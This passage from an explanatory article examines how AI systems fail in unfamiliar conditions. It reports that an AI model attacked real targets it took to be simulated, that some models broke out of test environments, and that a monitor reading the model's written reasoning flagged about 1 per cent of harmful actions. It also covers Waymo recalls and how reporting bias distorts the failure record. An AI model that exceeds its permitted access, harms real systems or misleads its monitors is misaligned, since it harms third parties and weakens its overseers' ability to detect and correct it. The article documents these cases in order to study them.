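The effect of a strong statement could also wear off. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of cases when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action largely because it has already been taking it.

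None of this fits well with the idea of many small, about equally important influences. But these influences are in the text, and a single sentence may act through thousands of features inside the model.

### What the behaviour leaves open

The model's behaviour can't show which of those features failed. In the replays from the decision to upload, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of runs without the added evidence and 88 per cent with it, but its actions hardly changed. Its internal signals that the target was real may have worked well but had little influence on what it did, just as a network could recognise the birds but did not rely on them. Or its written reasoning may not have accurately reflected those signals. Anthropic said in July that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed them to be simulated, but withdrew that claim in September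 as too strong.

Anthropic's researchers used a tool that translates a model's activations into a written description. At 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the description referred to something as real. The tool's descriptions sometimes contain fabricated details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

The research model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each block of ten actions carried an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, about 94 per cent of runs would stop within 500 actions. But if the model's decisions were strongly correlated, most runs might never stop. Anthropic says it does not know which case is closer to the truth.

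The mistake could also spread to a monitor, a second model that reads transcripts and flags dangerous behaviour. A monitor adds little protection if it gets its view of the situation from the model it is checking. When Anthropic tested one on the Mythos 5 run, it flagged about 1 per cent of the actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

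### Errors caught early

The records also contain milder failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on 22 September 2025, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. In this case the system itself had changed, since the recall covers software released from 20 August until before the 5 November release. Waymo's routine monitoring picked up the event about a month after the August release.

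Another car, a Waymo robotaxi with no passengers, met a flooded road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. It detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down but did not stop, Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports. Of these cases, this is about the closest to gradual failure, because the car responded to the hazard in the right way but not strongly enough. Waymo changed its operations the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. Even so, by 22 May, about two weeks after the recall, it had suspended service over flooded areas, SFist (2026) reports.

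### Which failures get reported

Cases like these don't show that AI systems mostly fail suddenly, because sudden failures are more likely to be reported. A taxi that blocks an ambulance gets into the news, but one that becomes slightly more hesitant in the rain does not. Suppose that of 1,000 failures in new conditions, 900 are gradual and 100 sudden. If half of the sudden failures reach the public record, but only one in a hundred of the gradual ones, the record will contain 50 sudden failures and nine gradual ones. Sudden failures will then make up about 85 per cent of the reports, though they are only a tenth of all failures.

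The same filter leaves out successes. Waymo published its figure of 7,000 dark traffic signals only because the evening had gone badly. Waymo says it had handled smaller power cuts without trouble before, but those left no comparable public record.

Companies also choose what to release. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative said at a regulator's conference on 9 January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Waymo at first claimed that its figures on stoppages were confidential, but released them three weeks later.

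Even serious failures can stay hidden until somebody looks for them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review that Anthropic began only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its models had broken out of a test environment. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth from January. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing else as severe.

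A complete search like this removes much of the selection effect for severe incidents, though it wasn't designed to count mild ones. It also doesn't give the failure rate that matters most here, because hardly any of the 481 million transcripts put a model in the same position as in the four incidents, with an exercise it could not finish and an open connection it was not supposed to have. When Anthropic built simulated versions of that situation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. Those rates are probably too high for ordinary use, because the program running the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour and some models correctly called it a simulation.
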